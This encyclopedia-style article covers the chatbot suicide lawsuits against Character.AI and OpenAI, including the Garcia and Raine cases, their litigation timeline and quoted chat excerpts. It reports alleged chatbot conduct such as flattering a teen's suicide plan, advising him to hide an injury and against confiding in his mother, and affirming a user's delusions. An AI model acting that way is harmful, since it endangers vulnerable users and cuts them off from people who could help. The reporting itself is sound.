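# Chatbot suicide lawsuits and the limits of deference to users

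## The lawsuits, and what deference to a user means

The chatbot suicide lawsuits are civil cases in the United States in which families, surviving users and state governments allege that chatbots went along with or encouraged users' suicidal thoughts. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, brought the first in October 2024 against Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Most of the later suits name OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The cases raise the question of whether chatbots should be designed to put a user's stated wishes or the user's safety first when the two conflict. Nearly all of the plaintiffs' accounts of the conversations remain allegations, and no court is known to have tested them at trial.

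Anyone who is thinking about suicide or worried about someone else can call or text 988 in the United States. People in other countries can find a local service through findahelpline.com.

### What a chatbot can defer to

Deference means letting the user's own account, wishes or judgment settle what the chatbot should do. Everyday use depends on it, since a chatbot that disputed a request to shorten a letter would be of little use. When a user is at risk, though, the developer has to decide separately whether the chatbot should believe what the user says, do what the user wants and trust the user's judgment, because it can do one without the others.

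Belief concerns what users say about themselves, such as their age, their mood, or what is happening to them. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a federal case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother in August 2025 and then died by suicide. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. If that is right, the chatbot had already erred by accepting a delusion as fact before any question of respecting his choices arose. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit in which a California man with bipolar disorder makes a similar claim about his own delusions.

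Users also have wishes about the conversation itself, including which subjects to discuss and whom to tell. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days earlier and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Their objection to its not alerting anyone doesn't depend on whether he asked for secrecy. A chatbot that tells nobody unless a rule requires it gives every user the privacy that some would have asked for.

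The hardest of the three is the user's judgment of their own good. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, though not by suicide. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' allegations that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her medicine, without any doctor's approval, and praised her for refusing a blood test. By their account, the chatbot treated her view of her own treatment as final. The question is simpler for children, whose judgment the law already treats as incomplete, but not every such case involves a child. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the people who died in five of the early ChatGPT suits as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so a rule for minors would not cover three of the five.

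Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT steered users rather than deferring to them. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that lawyers for the Habib family claim ChatGPT led Mathias, unprompted, into philosophical conversations about suffering and death. Wan's parents claim that the chatbot urged her to keep her plan from her doctors. A system that introduces an idea is steering the user, and training it to defer less might not fix that. Steering is harder to distinguish from deference when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Weeks of agreement can strengthen the view the model began by accepting, which makes it hard to tell from a transcript whether the model was following the user or leading them.

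Much of the argument in later cases is about default deference, the deference a model shows when no rule clearly settles how it should respond. A developer can write a rule for an explicit request for help with self-harm. Suicidal ideation is much broader, covering thoughts of ending one's life with or without a plan or intent to act. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide on it each week. That 0.15 per cent of users must include people in very different positions, and the developer's default will apply to all of them.

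One common response is a crisis referral, which points the user to a helpline, emergency service or trusted person. A chatbot can give a referral and still defer to the user by then carrying on as the user wishes. The parties dispute whether a referral is enough. The type of product also matters. Character.AI offers companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or fictional character rather than as a tool. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, though the plaintiffs argue that its memory and humanlike manner led users to treat it as a confidant.

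### The course of the litigation

A civil suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's version of events and the legal claims based on it. The defendant then files an answer, which admits or denies the allegations and raises defences. Each document presents one side's case and is not evidence that the events happened as described.

Garcia filed her lawsuit in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after long use of a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired the founders. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to go forward, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the companies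 agreed to settle it along with four others, and Judge Anne Conway dismissed it, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). Duffy, reporting for CNN, places the other four in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties have not made the terms public. They had 90 days, until early April, to complete the settlement or ask the court to reopen the case, and there is no known public confirmation that they completed it.

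By then the centre of the litigation had moved to California. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

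Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, according to the *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) from Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations that brought them. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm McGuireWoods, dates one of them, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, to 6 November. Four of the seven suits concern people who died by suicide, and living users brought the other three over psychological harm.

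The plaintiffs in those seven cases then asked for a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits before one judge. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case, but the judge handles the shared disputes over evidence and law together. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and joined *Raine* to eleven other cases as JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of the estate of Soelberg's mother, opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge could take over, which stopped further motions over discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and challenges to the complaints.

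Since then the number of claims has grown quickly. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's death by suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). At a hearing in San Francisco on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Those figures include claims of harm other than suicide.

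At least eleven states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight have the same lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages, but each filed in its own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. These cases differ from the families' cases because a court could decide whether the company misled the public without settling why any one person died. Texas then sued under its consumer protection law, and OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT's safeguards and wanted industry-wide standards (Fox 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Oregon later sued for $2 billion (Konnath, 2026, Law360).

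| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida | Daily Journal |
| 21 May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's claims go forward | Bloomberg Law |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI in San Francisco | Bloomberg Law |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI in California | Tech Justice Law |
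| 7 January 2026 | Judge dismisses *Garcia* after Character.AI and Google agree to settle it and four other suits | The Daily Record |
| 3 February 2026 | Court joins *Raine* and eleven other cases in JCCP 5431 | San Francisco Superior Court |
| 13 April 2026 | Federal judge lets the Soelberg estate's separate suit continue | Legal Newsline |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Bernard and Hendrix |
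| 11 June 2026 | Canadian mother sues over her daughter's death | Law360 |
| 1 July 2026 | California man with bipolar disorder sues | Law360 |
| 24 July 2026 | Lawyers tell the San Francisco judge to expect 50 or more suits | Swift |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sue; four private suits, including the Habib family's, reach the San Francisco court | Bernard and Hendrix |
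| October 2026 | Wan's parents sue in San Francisco | IBTimes UK |
| Late October 2026 | Texas sues | Fox 7 Austin |
| 17 November 2026 | Oregon sues | Konnath |

A search of coverage through December 2026 found no report of a ruling on the merits, a trial date or a settlement in JCCP 5431, but it could have missed an order.

The coordinated cases began with claims about one model, GPT-4o, which Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes as the allegedly defective product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. Mathias Habib's exchange about ending his life took place on 30 March, so if he was using the ordinary app, his parents' case must concern a later model. Tech Justice Law expects that case to join the same proceeding, so the judge may have to consider both GPT-4o and a product that OpenAI offered after it had begun changing its safeguards.

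### Allegation and finding

None of the decisions so far is a finding, which is a conclusion that a judge or jury reaches after weighing the evidence. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a complaint, the judge generally assumes that the facts in it are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Garcia's success in May 2025 therefore established that she could try to prove her case. The coordination order decided where and how the California suits would proceed, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that coordination does not address the merits. In April, the federal judge in the Soelberg case decided only that a related state suit was no reason to dismiss the federal one.

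A settlement is not a finding of liability either. Companies settle both strong and weak cases, for reasons that include legal costs, publicity and the risk of losing. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings in the Character.AI cases contain no admission of liability. The agreements also ended the best chance of an early verdict on whether a chatbot's design had contributed to a death.

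Some claims about these cases rest on one party's account. According to LBCI, the Habib family says police investigators identified Mathias's long philosophical exchanges with ChatGPT as a contributing factor in his death. No court is known to have examined the police work behind that claim. OpenAI says, based on its own reading of Adam Raine's chat history, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, but that count doesn't show what the chatbot wrote between those referrals. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so even a court that accepted every line of a transcript would still have to decide what part the chatbot played.

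## What the chat records in Garcia and Raine are said to show

The best-known chat records in the litigation are those of Sewell Setzer, who died at 14, and Adam Raine, who died at 16. After each death, the parents found the conversations and quoted parts of them in court, arguing that the chatbot had gone along with their son's suicidal thoughts. The companies dispute some of that account, and no court has made findings on any of it.

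### Sewell Setzer and a Character.AI persona

Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets a user write one side of a story while the model writes the other. He wrote under several invented names, mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) recounts that he developed a relationship with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen. His mother, Megan Garcia, says in CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* that she thought he was talking to friends, playing games and watching sports on his phone. She learned only after his death that he had been in what she calls a virtual romantic and sexual relationship.

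He was also sleeping badly and getting into trouble at school during those months. Late in 2023 he had five sessions with a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Garcia alleges that Character.AI caused these problems and that the therapist didn't know he was using it. The timing fits her claim, since he had been on the app for more than six months by then, but he could also have spent more time on the app because he was already unhappy.

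When Sewell first wrote openly about suicide, the character immediately and strongly discouraged him, according to Tubefilter (2024). Garcia alleges that the character also kept returning to the subject, asked whether he had a plan and, when he voiced doubts about it, told him that they were no reason to stop. In their last exchange he referred to suicide only indirectly, and the character answered affectionately and in role. Tubefilter argues that chatbots can't pick up hidden meanings as people can. That might explain the last reply, but not the alleged replies to messages in which his meaning was plain.

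According to Nover's summary of Garcia's suit, the chatbot never broke character or gave the 14-year-old a helpline. Even its objection was made in the role of a fictional queen. Tubefilter adds that nobody at the company appears to have reviewed his messages.

Character.AI showed a notice in each chat that the characters' words were made up. But Laurie Segall, a media executive whose team tested the app, told CBS News that when they asked one character whether it was human, it claimed to be a person sitting behind a screen. Garcia argues that a child experiences such a conversation as one with another child or a real person.

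The main fact the company disputes is who wrote the sexual messages. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies and had written the most graphic ones himself. Garcia's side accepts that users can edit replies and that the app labels edited ones, but says she cannot see the originals. Ruoti's statement does not address the replies about suicide. Because the case settled, no jury compared the family's copies with the company's logs.

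### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam's parents quote far more of his conversations. Their account in *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) begins in September 2024, when he was using ChatGPT for geometry, chemistry and Spanish homework. He also asked it about universities, how to become a doctor and the rules for teenage drivers. By November he was discussing music, martial arts and comics with it.

Late that autumn, he asked why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. After he mentioned that his grandmother and dog had died, ChatGPT told him that feeling nothing after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself. When he wrote that life had no meaning, the chatbot named the philosophies closest to his view, added that people can still choose how to live, and asked what mattered to him. He answered that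 he lived for his family.

Adam Raine's parents treat these replies as the start of the harm, because ChatGPT did not end the conversation or suggest that he see a professional. Individually, the replies are unremarkable, and a kind teacher might have given similar ones. But a teacher could also have spoken to his parents or a school counsellor.

In December Adam mentioned suicide in connection with his anxiety. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had no reason to feel ashamed and that many anxious people have similar thoughts. His parents say that it later began to give him information about methods as well as sympathy. The date is uncertain. The introduction to their complaint puts the change in January 2025, the detailed account places it only in the months after December, and Fortune (2025) reports that he began asking about methods in December. The Raines are clearer about the pattern.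 They say Adam would ask a question, ChatGPT would answer it, sometimes with a crisis referral, and he would then ask for more.

On 10 March he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". In later messages he wrote that he intended to act that night. Raine and Raine accept that ChatGPT answered each of those messages with a gentle suggestion to seek help, but object that it then continued the conversation.

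Adam Raine's parents allege that he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April. After the first attempt, ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was not a sign of weakness and answered his questions about it. After the second, on 24 March, he asked whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT advised him on hiding it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the injury and that she hadn't said anything. ChatGPT replied that his pain was invisible to the one person who should have been paying attention, but that he was not invisible to ChatGPT.

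The third attempt came on 27 March, and this time ChatGPT warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. According to Raine and Raine, ChatGPT told him it would be wise, for now, to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Adam then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It offered to help him think about who might be safest if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, or to keep the matter between the two of them.

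On 4 April ChatGPT gave him first-aid advice for a new injury. Over the next few days, his parents allege, it discussed his plans in admiring, literary language, told him his timing made sense and offered to help him write to his parents. In the hours before he died on 11 April, it allegedly gave him more practical help but also invited him to talk about why he was asking.

### Which of the replies were deference

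The alleged replies fall into six kinds, and only some of them are deference.

| Kind of reply | Alleged example | Is it deference? |
|---|---|---|
| Referring to help | ChatGPT suggests medical attention after an attempt | No, though the chatbot may defer straight afterwards |
| Validating feelings | ChatGPT tells Adam that he need not feel ashamed of his thoughts | Not by itself |
| Affirming the plan | ChatGPT tells Adam that his timing makes sense | Yes, to his judgment, with praise added |
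| Giving practical help | ChatGPT answers Adam's questions about methods | Yes, to his wishes, where he had asked |
| Accepting a fictional frame | The character answers Sewell's messages about suicide in role | Yes, to the account of the conversation as a story |
| Discouraging disclosure | ChatGPT advises Adam against letting his family find out | No, where he wants them to know |

A crisis referral departs slightly from deference, because the chatbot brings up something the user hasn't asked for, but the chatbot can soon go back to deferring. When ChatGPT gave Adam first-aid advice on 4 April, he replied that the injury was minor. Raine and Raine allege that ChatGPT accepted this and moved on to his depression. It had a photograph of the injury and information about the earlier attempts, so it had good reason to doubt him. When he later asked whether he should have the injury checked,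 it did suggest medical attention.

A listener can accept that someone's pain is real without deferring to what the person concludes from it. ChatGPT allegedly did this on 10 March, when it took Adam's distress seriously and sided with the part of him that hesitated. Two weeks later, in the exchange about his mother, it also accepted his interpretation of her silence. It told him that she had failed to notice him, though it could not know whether she had seen the injury or understood what it was.

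A chatbot can leave a choice to the user without affirming it, and even someone who wanted chatbots to defer to adults on nearly everything would have no reason to want them to admire Adam's plan. These replies are better described as sycophancy than as deference. Practical help is the clearest case of deference to a user's wishes, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT also volunteered information Adam hadn't requested. A rule against answering his questions would therefore cover only part of the alleged behaviour.

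Fiction raised a different problem in each case. Character.AI offered role-play, and a character that kept stepping out of the story would have disappointed most users. But when Sewell wrote about suicide, he could have been speaking in character or as himself, and the model allegedly answered as if his words were part of the story. ChatGPT had no ongoing role to maintain. Adam's parents allege that it still treated part of one conversation as fiction, although he had already told it about his own suicidal thoughts. In both cases, the developer has to decide how much evidence should override the user's description of a conversation.

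Discouraging disclosure is much harder to explain as deference. On 27 March Adam allegedly wanted someone to find out and stop him. A chatbot that put his wishes first would have helped him reach that person, preferably in a safer and more direct way than he had in mind. ChatGPT advised against it and offered itself in place of his family. Training the model to defer less might not have prevented that reply, and in this case deferring to what he had just asked for would have served him better.

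ChatGPT may have been deferring to what it treated as Adam's settled preference for secrecy. He had told it that nobody else knew about his attempts, and on 24 March he had asked for help that made sense only if he wanted to hide an injury. But that same day he had also tried to show the injury to his mother. His messages expressed both a wish to hide and a wish to be noticed, and an instruction to respect his wishes would not have settled which one ChatGPT should follow. If it did choose secrecy for consistency, it held him to that choice after he had expressed the opposite one.

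The Raines' explanation is harsher. They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged and that the model displaced Adam's family as a result. The exchange is consistent with that, but also with a model that had learned to sound warm and available in every conversation, without anyone at OpenAI intending it to compete with Adam's mother. The chat would read the same in both cases, so the question of intent depends on evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

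The Raines' quotation omits some words between ChatGPT's request that he not leave the sign and its invitation to let the chat be the first place where someone saw him. The missing words could soften the reply, for instance if ChatGPT urged him to tell someone directly, but they would have to be emphatic to outweigh its advice a few minutes earlier to avoid opening up to his mother.

J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". But in the complaint he helped to bring, ChatGPT sometimes resists and sometimes warns, and on 27 March it discourages Adam's wish to be found, which might have brought him help. This account is arguably worse for OpenAI, because the company can't blame that advice on too much respect for what Adam wanted.

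### OpenAI's reading of the same record

According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI said in a November 2025 court filing that Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company says ChatGPT referred him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. In his last weeks, according to the filing, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. OpenAI says that, by his own account, he had also found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the filing also names misuse of ChatGPT as a possible cause, which is an argument about legal responsibility.

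The parents' own complaint supports the claim about earlier risk, since it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history makes it harder to argue that the chatbot was the only cause of his death. But the chatbot could still have contributed, and people with a long history of suicidal thoughts may be the most affected by a bad reply. Raine and Raine also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, which would mean his risk was visible at the time.

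If the information Adam Raine found elsewhere included the same facts, ChatGPT's practical help may have added little to what he knew. But that information would not explain why ChatGPT praised his plan or advised him against letting his family find out.

OpenAI bases its claim about ignored cries for help on what Adam told ChatGPT. But his father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a United States Senate committee that the family had "no idea Adam was suicidal or struggling the way he was". When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. Both accounts could be sincere. Adam may have believed on 24 March that his mother had seen his injury and chosen to say nothing, while she may not have noticed it. The chat log records what he believed about his family but doesn't show whether he was right. ChatGPT had no means of checking his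 account of his relationships when it accepted it, and OpenAI is now relying on that account.

The number of referrals is also less certain than it appears in the filing. Lawyers for the Raines gave Adam's account data to *The Washington Post*. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that an analysis of the data found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 includes suggestions that he talk to people he trusted, so the two counts may measure different things. A *New York Times* report reprinted in the Oman Observer says that Adam saw messages about helplines "again and again", particularly when he asked for specific information. If so, many of the referrals came in the same conversations as the alleged practical help, and a high count fits either side's account.

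Adam's parents, Raine and Raine, say that by their own count ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. The comparison proves little, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, and ChatGPT's answers are often much longer than the messages that prompt them.

### The adults and Mathias Habib

The suits over adults contain similar allegations, but not the argument that the user was too young to judge. All Global News reports that Zane Shamblin, 23, and Joshua Enneking, 26, both had long conversations with ChatGPT just before they died by suicide, and that it allegedly did not try to dissuade either of them. Shamblin also first used ChatGPT for homework, according to PolitiFact.

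One exchange in the Shamblin suit resembles Adam's of 27 March. Shamblin allegedly told ChatGPT he was thinking of waiting so he could attend his brother's graduation. According to All Global News, ChatGPT replied that missing the ceremony would not be a failure. This reply made it easier for him to set aside his reason to delay. ChatGPT could have deferred to him by taking the graduation seriously. Shamblin was an adult, so age limits and parental controls would not have changed the exchange, and the law would ordinarily have treated his decisions as his own.

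The family of Mathias Habib, the Lebanese 15-year-old, says he did not use the chatbot excessively, whereas Adam was allegedly spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. If Mathias's family is right, a safeguard triggered by heavy use or growing attachment could miss a boy like him. However, much less has been made public about his conversations than about Adam's, and almost all of it comes from his family and their lawyers.

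### What chat logs can establish

A genuine log can establish that a system gave a particular reply to a particular message, which would be enough to prove some serious failures. If ChatGPT wrote the 27 March reply that the Raines quote, then a product with suicide safeguards advised a 16-year-old to keep his family from finding out on the day of an attempt. Good replies on other days would not make that one acceptable. The log can't settle whether the reply contributed to his death, because it can't show what he would have done if he had received a different answer.

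The logs in these cases are also incomplete. Tech Justice Law Project's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), an article reposted by an organisation that represents several of the families, recounts how Garcia reset her son's password and recovered "some of his exchanges". She would have seen any edited replies in place of the originals. For Adam, OpenAI has the full transcripts, and its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The company first gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In an update that December, it said that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. If the family had been hiding unhelpful passages, they would have had a reason to keep more of the transcripts sealed.

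Currier (2025) quotes *The Washington Post* as saying in late December 2025 that the full conversations in the ChatGPT death cases were not public and that the Raines' lawyers had supplied the analysis of Adam's account. The newspaper's figures therefore depend on the family's access to the records, just as OpenAI's count of referrals depends on its own. The excerpts also contain inconsistencies. The introduction to Raine and Raine places the offer to help Adam write to his parents five days before his death, but the detailed account dates the same exchange to 10 April, the day before he died. The difference affects any estimate of how quickly the conversations got worse.

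Even complete, accurate transcripts from every lawsuit would not show how often chatbots respond this way, because lawyers select cases in which someone died or was seriously harmed. A person who called a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it has no reason to sue, and neither does someone who ignored a bad reply. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT. With that many users, fifty lawsuits could mean that dangerous replies are very rare, or that they are common but seldom followed by a death.

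To find the rate, researchers would need a random sample of conversations in which users mention suicidal thoughts, chosen without regard to what happened to the users. They could then count how often the chatbot referred the user to help, assisted with a plan or discouraged the user from telling anyone. Measuring the effect on deaths would be even harder, because researchers would have to follow those users over time and compare them with people at similar risk who received different replies or did not use a chatbot.

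## The families' and states' view: stop the conversation and tell someone

The families argue that a chatbot should stop deferring to a user at the first clear sign of suicidal intent. Adam Raine's parents argue in their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (Edelson PC, 2025), that any reasonable system would have treated his messages as an emergency, suggested that he seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. They want a hard stop, which automatically ends or blocks a conversation when software detects suicidal intent, and an alert to someone outside the conversation. Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI "had no mechanisms to protect Sewell or notify an adult" (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

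The accounts of what the chatbots wrote in these cases are still allegations. But the argument for a hard stop is about how to design a product for millions of people, so it could be right even if a jury rejected parts of either family's account.

### Why the families would override the user

The argument begins by comparing the harm each possible mistake could do. If ChatGPT cuts someone off needlessly, they lose a conversation and can start another the next day, but if it carries on with someone who means to act, the result may be irreversible. The Raines' lawyers call this risk "the highest possible" and say that it outweighs any benefit of the design.

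They also say that OpenAI could foresee the danger. Edelson PC quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged two or three of Adam's messages a week for self-harm in December 2024, and more than 20 a week by April 2025.

For minors, the families have a further argument that doesn't depend on how likely a death is. Adam's parents believe that a 16-year-old cannot give up protections that the law entrusts to adults. They cite a California statute that, with limited exceptions, requires a parent or guardian to be involved before a minor receives mental health treatment or counselling. In their view, ChatGPT was in effect counselling Adam and bypassed that requirement. If they are right, his wish for secrecy was no reason not to tell his parents. The exceptions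 complicate this, because they imply that some minors should be able to get help before a parent knows, and a rule that always notified parents would not allow for those cases.

The complaint also compares how ChatGPT handles suicide with how it handles copyright. ChatGPT refuses to supply song lyrics, film scripts or the full text of a book, and it once refused Adam's request for a picture of a famous person. The Raines conclude that OpenAI could have ended his conversations about suicide and chose not to. They add that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, called for refusing outright to provide copyrighted material but only for "extra care" over suicide.

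If the lawyers have read the Model Spec correctly, the comparison is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities but weaker evidence about hard stops. In the refusals they quote, ChatGPT turns down one request and leaves the conversation open. After refusing to make the picture, it offered to help with something else. OpenAI could evidently have built a firm refusal to discuss suicide methods, which the Raines also want. But the refusals don't show that it had a working way to end whole conversations, and suicidal intent is harder to recognise than a request for a book.

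### The claim that the design hooks users

The families don't trust the companies to decide when attention has become harmful, because they think the companies depend on users' attention. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, says in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that companies are racing to build products that "monetize user attention and intimacy". Her organisation isn't neutral, because it has worked as an expert consultant to the Raines' lawyers, as its *Litigation Case Study* describes.

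Garcia told the senators that AI companies had designed chatbots "to hook our children". She cited their humanlike mannerisms, constant agreement, encouragement of long conversations and memory for personal details. The Raines list nearly the same features for ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI turned the memory feature on by default, and that Adam and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

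State attorneys general make this claim too. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October 2026 treat some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. States had used a similar argument against Meta over social media. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note that the eight states allege risks to "children and other vulnerable users", so their case isn't confined to minors.

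The states agree with the families about what went wrong, but that doesn't necessarily mean they want chatbots to end conversations about suicide immediately. They allege, among other harms, that ChatGPT failed to discourage suicide, and a chatbot has to keep talking, at least briefly, to discourage anyone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also wrote to OpenAI in September 2025, citing what happened to Adam and the lack of effective safeguards.

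Adam paid a monthly fee for ChatGPT, so longer conversations added to OpenAI's computing costs without directly earning it more money from him. But attachment could keep a subscriber from cancelling. The Raines also link the features to OpenAI's growth, pointing out that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after it launched GPT-4o.

They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) connects the company's concern about flattery to an update OpenAI released in April 2025 and then withdrew. Most of the exchanges in the Raines' complaint are from earlier months, so the admission can't by itself show how the model behaved then. It also doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the flattery in order to keep people talking.

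### Michael Lines and the case for stopping adults

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian who survived a suicide attempt in 2025, makes this argument on behalf of adults, though much of it sounds like an argument about children. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he suffered a brain injury in an assault in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. At first he used ChatGPT once or twice a month, for things like meal plans and weightlifting. By late 2024 he was asking it about pain and relationships and had told it about his diagnosis and medication.

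In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight. On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he believed he was the "son of man" but was also "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". ChatGPT allegedly replied that he might have a divine calling and that doubt was part of the journey. On 28 March, after weeks of such conversations, he asked it for help. His lawyers say it answered as if it were God and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

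If the quotations are accurate, Lines had given ChatGPT two accounts of himself, one of which was that he might be ill. Taking that worry seriously would have given ChatGPT a reason to suggest a doctor. The alleged fault, as in some of Adam's exchanges, was partly a failure to take account of what the user said.

Lines's lawyers cannot argue that he was too young to decide for himself, so they rely on his illness. They say that OpenAI knew of his condition because he had mentioned it repeatedly. They also say that selling the same product without changes or warnings gave people with serious mental illness an inferior and dangerous service. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Straits Times that the company was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards support (*California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled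 delusions, led to self-harm*, 2026).

Lines asks for automatic termination for everyone, with or without a diagnosis, which goes further than the reasons for it. A bereaved adult who wanted to talk about a relative's suicide could be cut off in the same way as someone in a manic episode. His lawyers could reply that a chatbot can't diagnose its users and that being cut off does a healthy adult little harm. Those points support a precaution, but they aren't evidence that most adults have lost the capacity to decide what to discuss.

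Stopping the conversation might also have come late for Lines. He says he discussed his religious delusions for weeks before telling ChatGPT that he wanted to end his life. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI should have flagged the combination of bipolar disorder and grandiose beliefs well before then. That would require a much broader trigger than talk of self-harm, and the orders Lines requests don't include one.

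Lines's lawyers point to a later exchange as proof that OpenAI could have protected him all along. In October 2025, after the company had updated its safeguards, Lines again asked GPT-4o to speak as God. It replied that it couldn't impersonate a divine being but could stay with him in the moment. If this was a better reply than the ones he received in March, it suggests that a chatbot can sometimes refuse a dangerous role without ending the conversation.

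### What the suits ask courts to order

Lines and the Raines request many of the same orders. The differences show which demands depend on the user's age.

| Order | Raine | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| End conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up | All users | All users |
| Build in refusals of questions about methods that users cannot get round | All users | All users |
| Warn clearly about psychological dependency | All users | All users |
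| Submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Yes | Yes |
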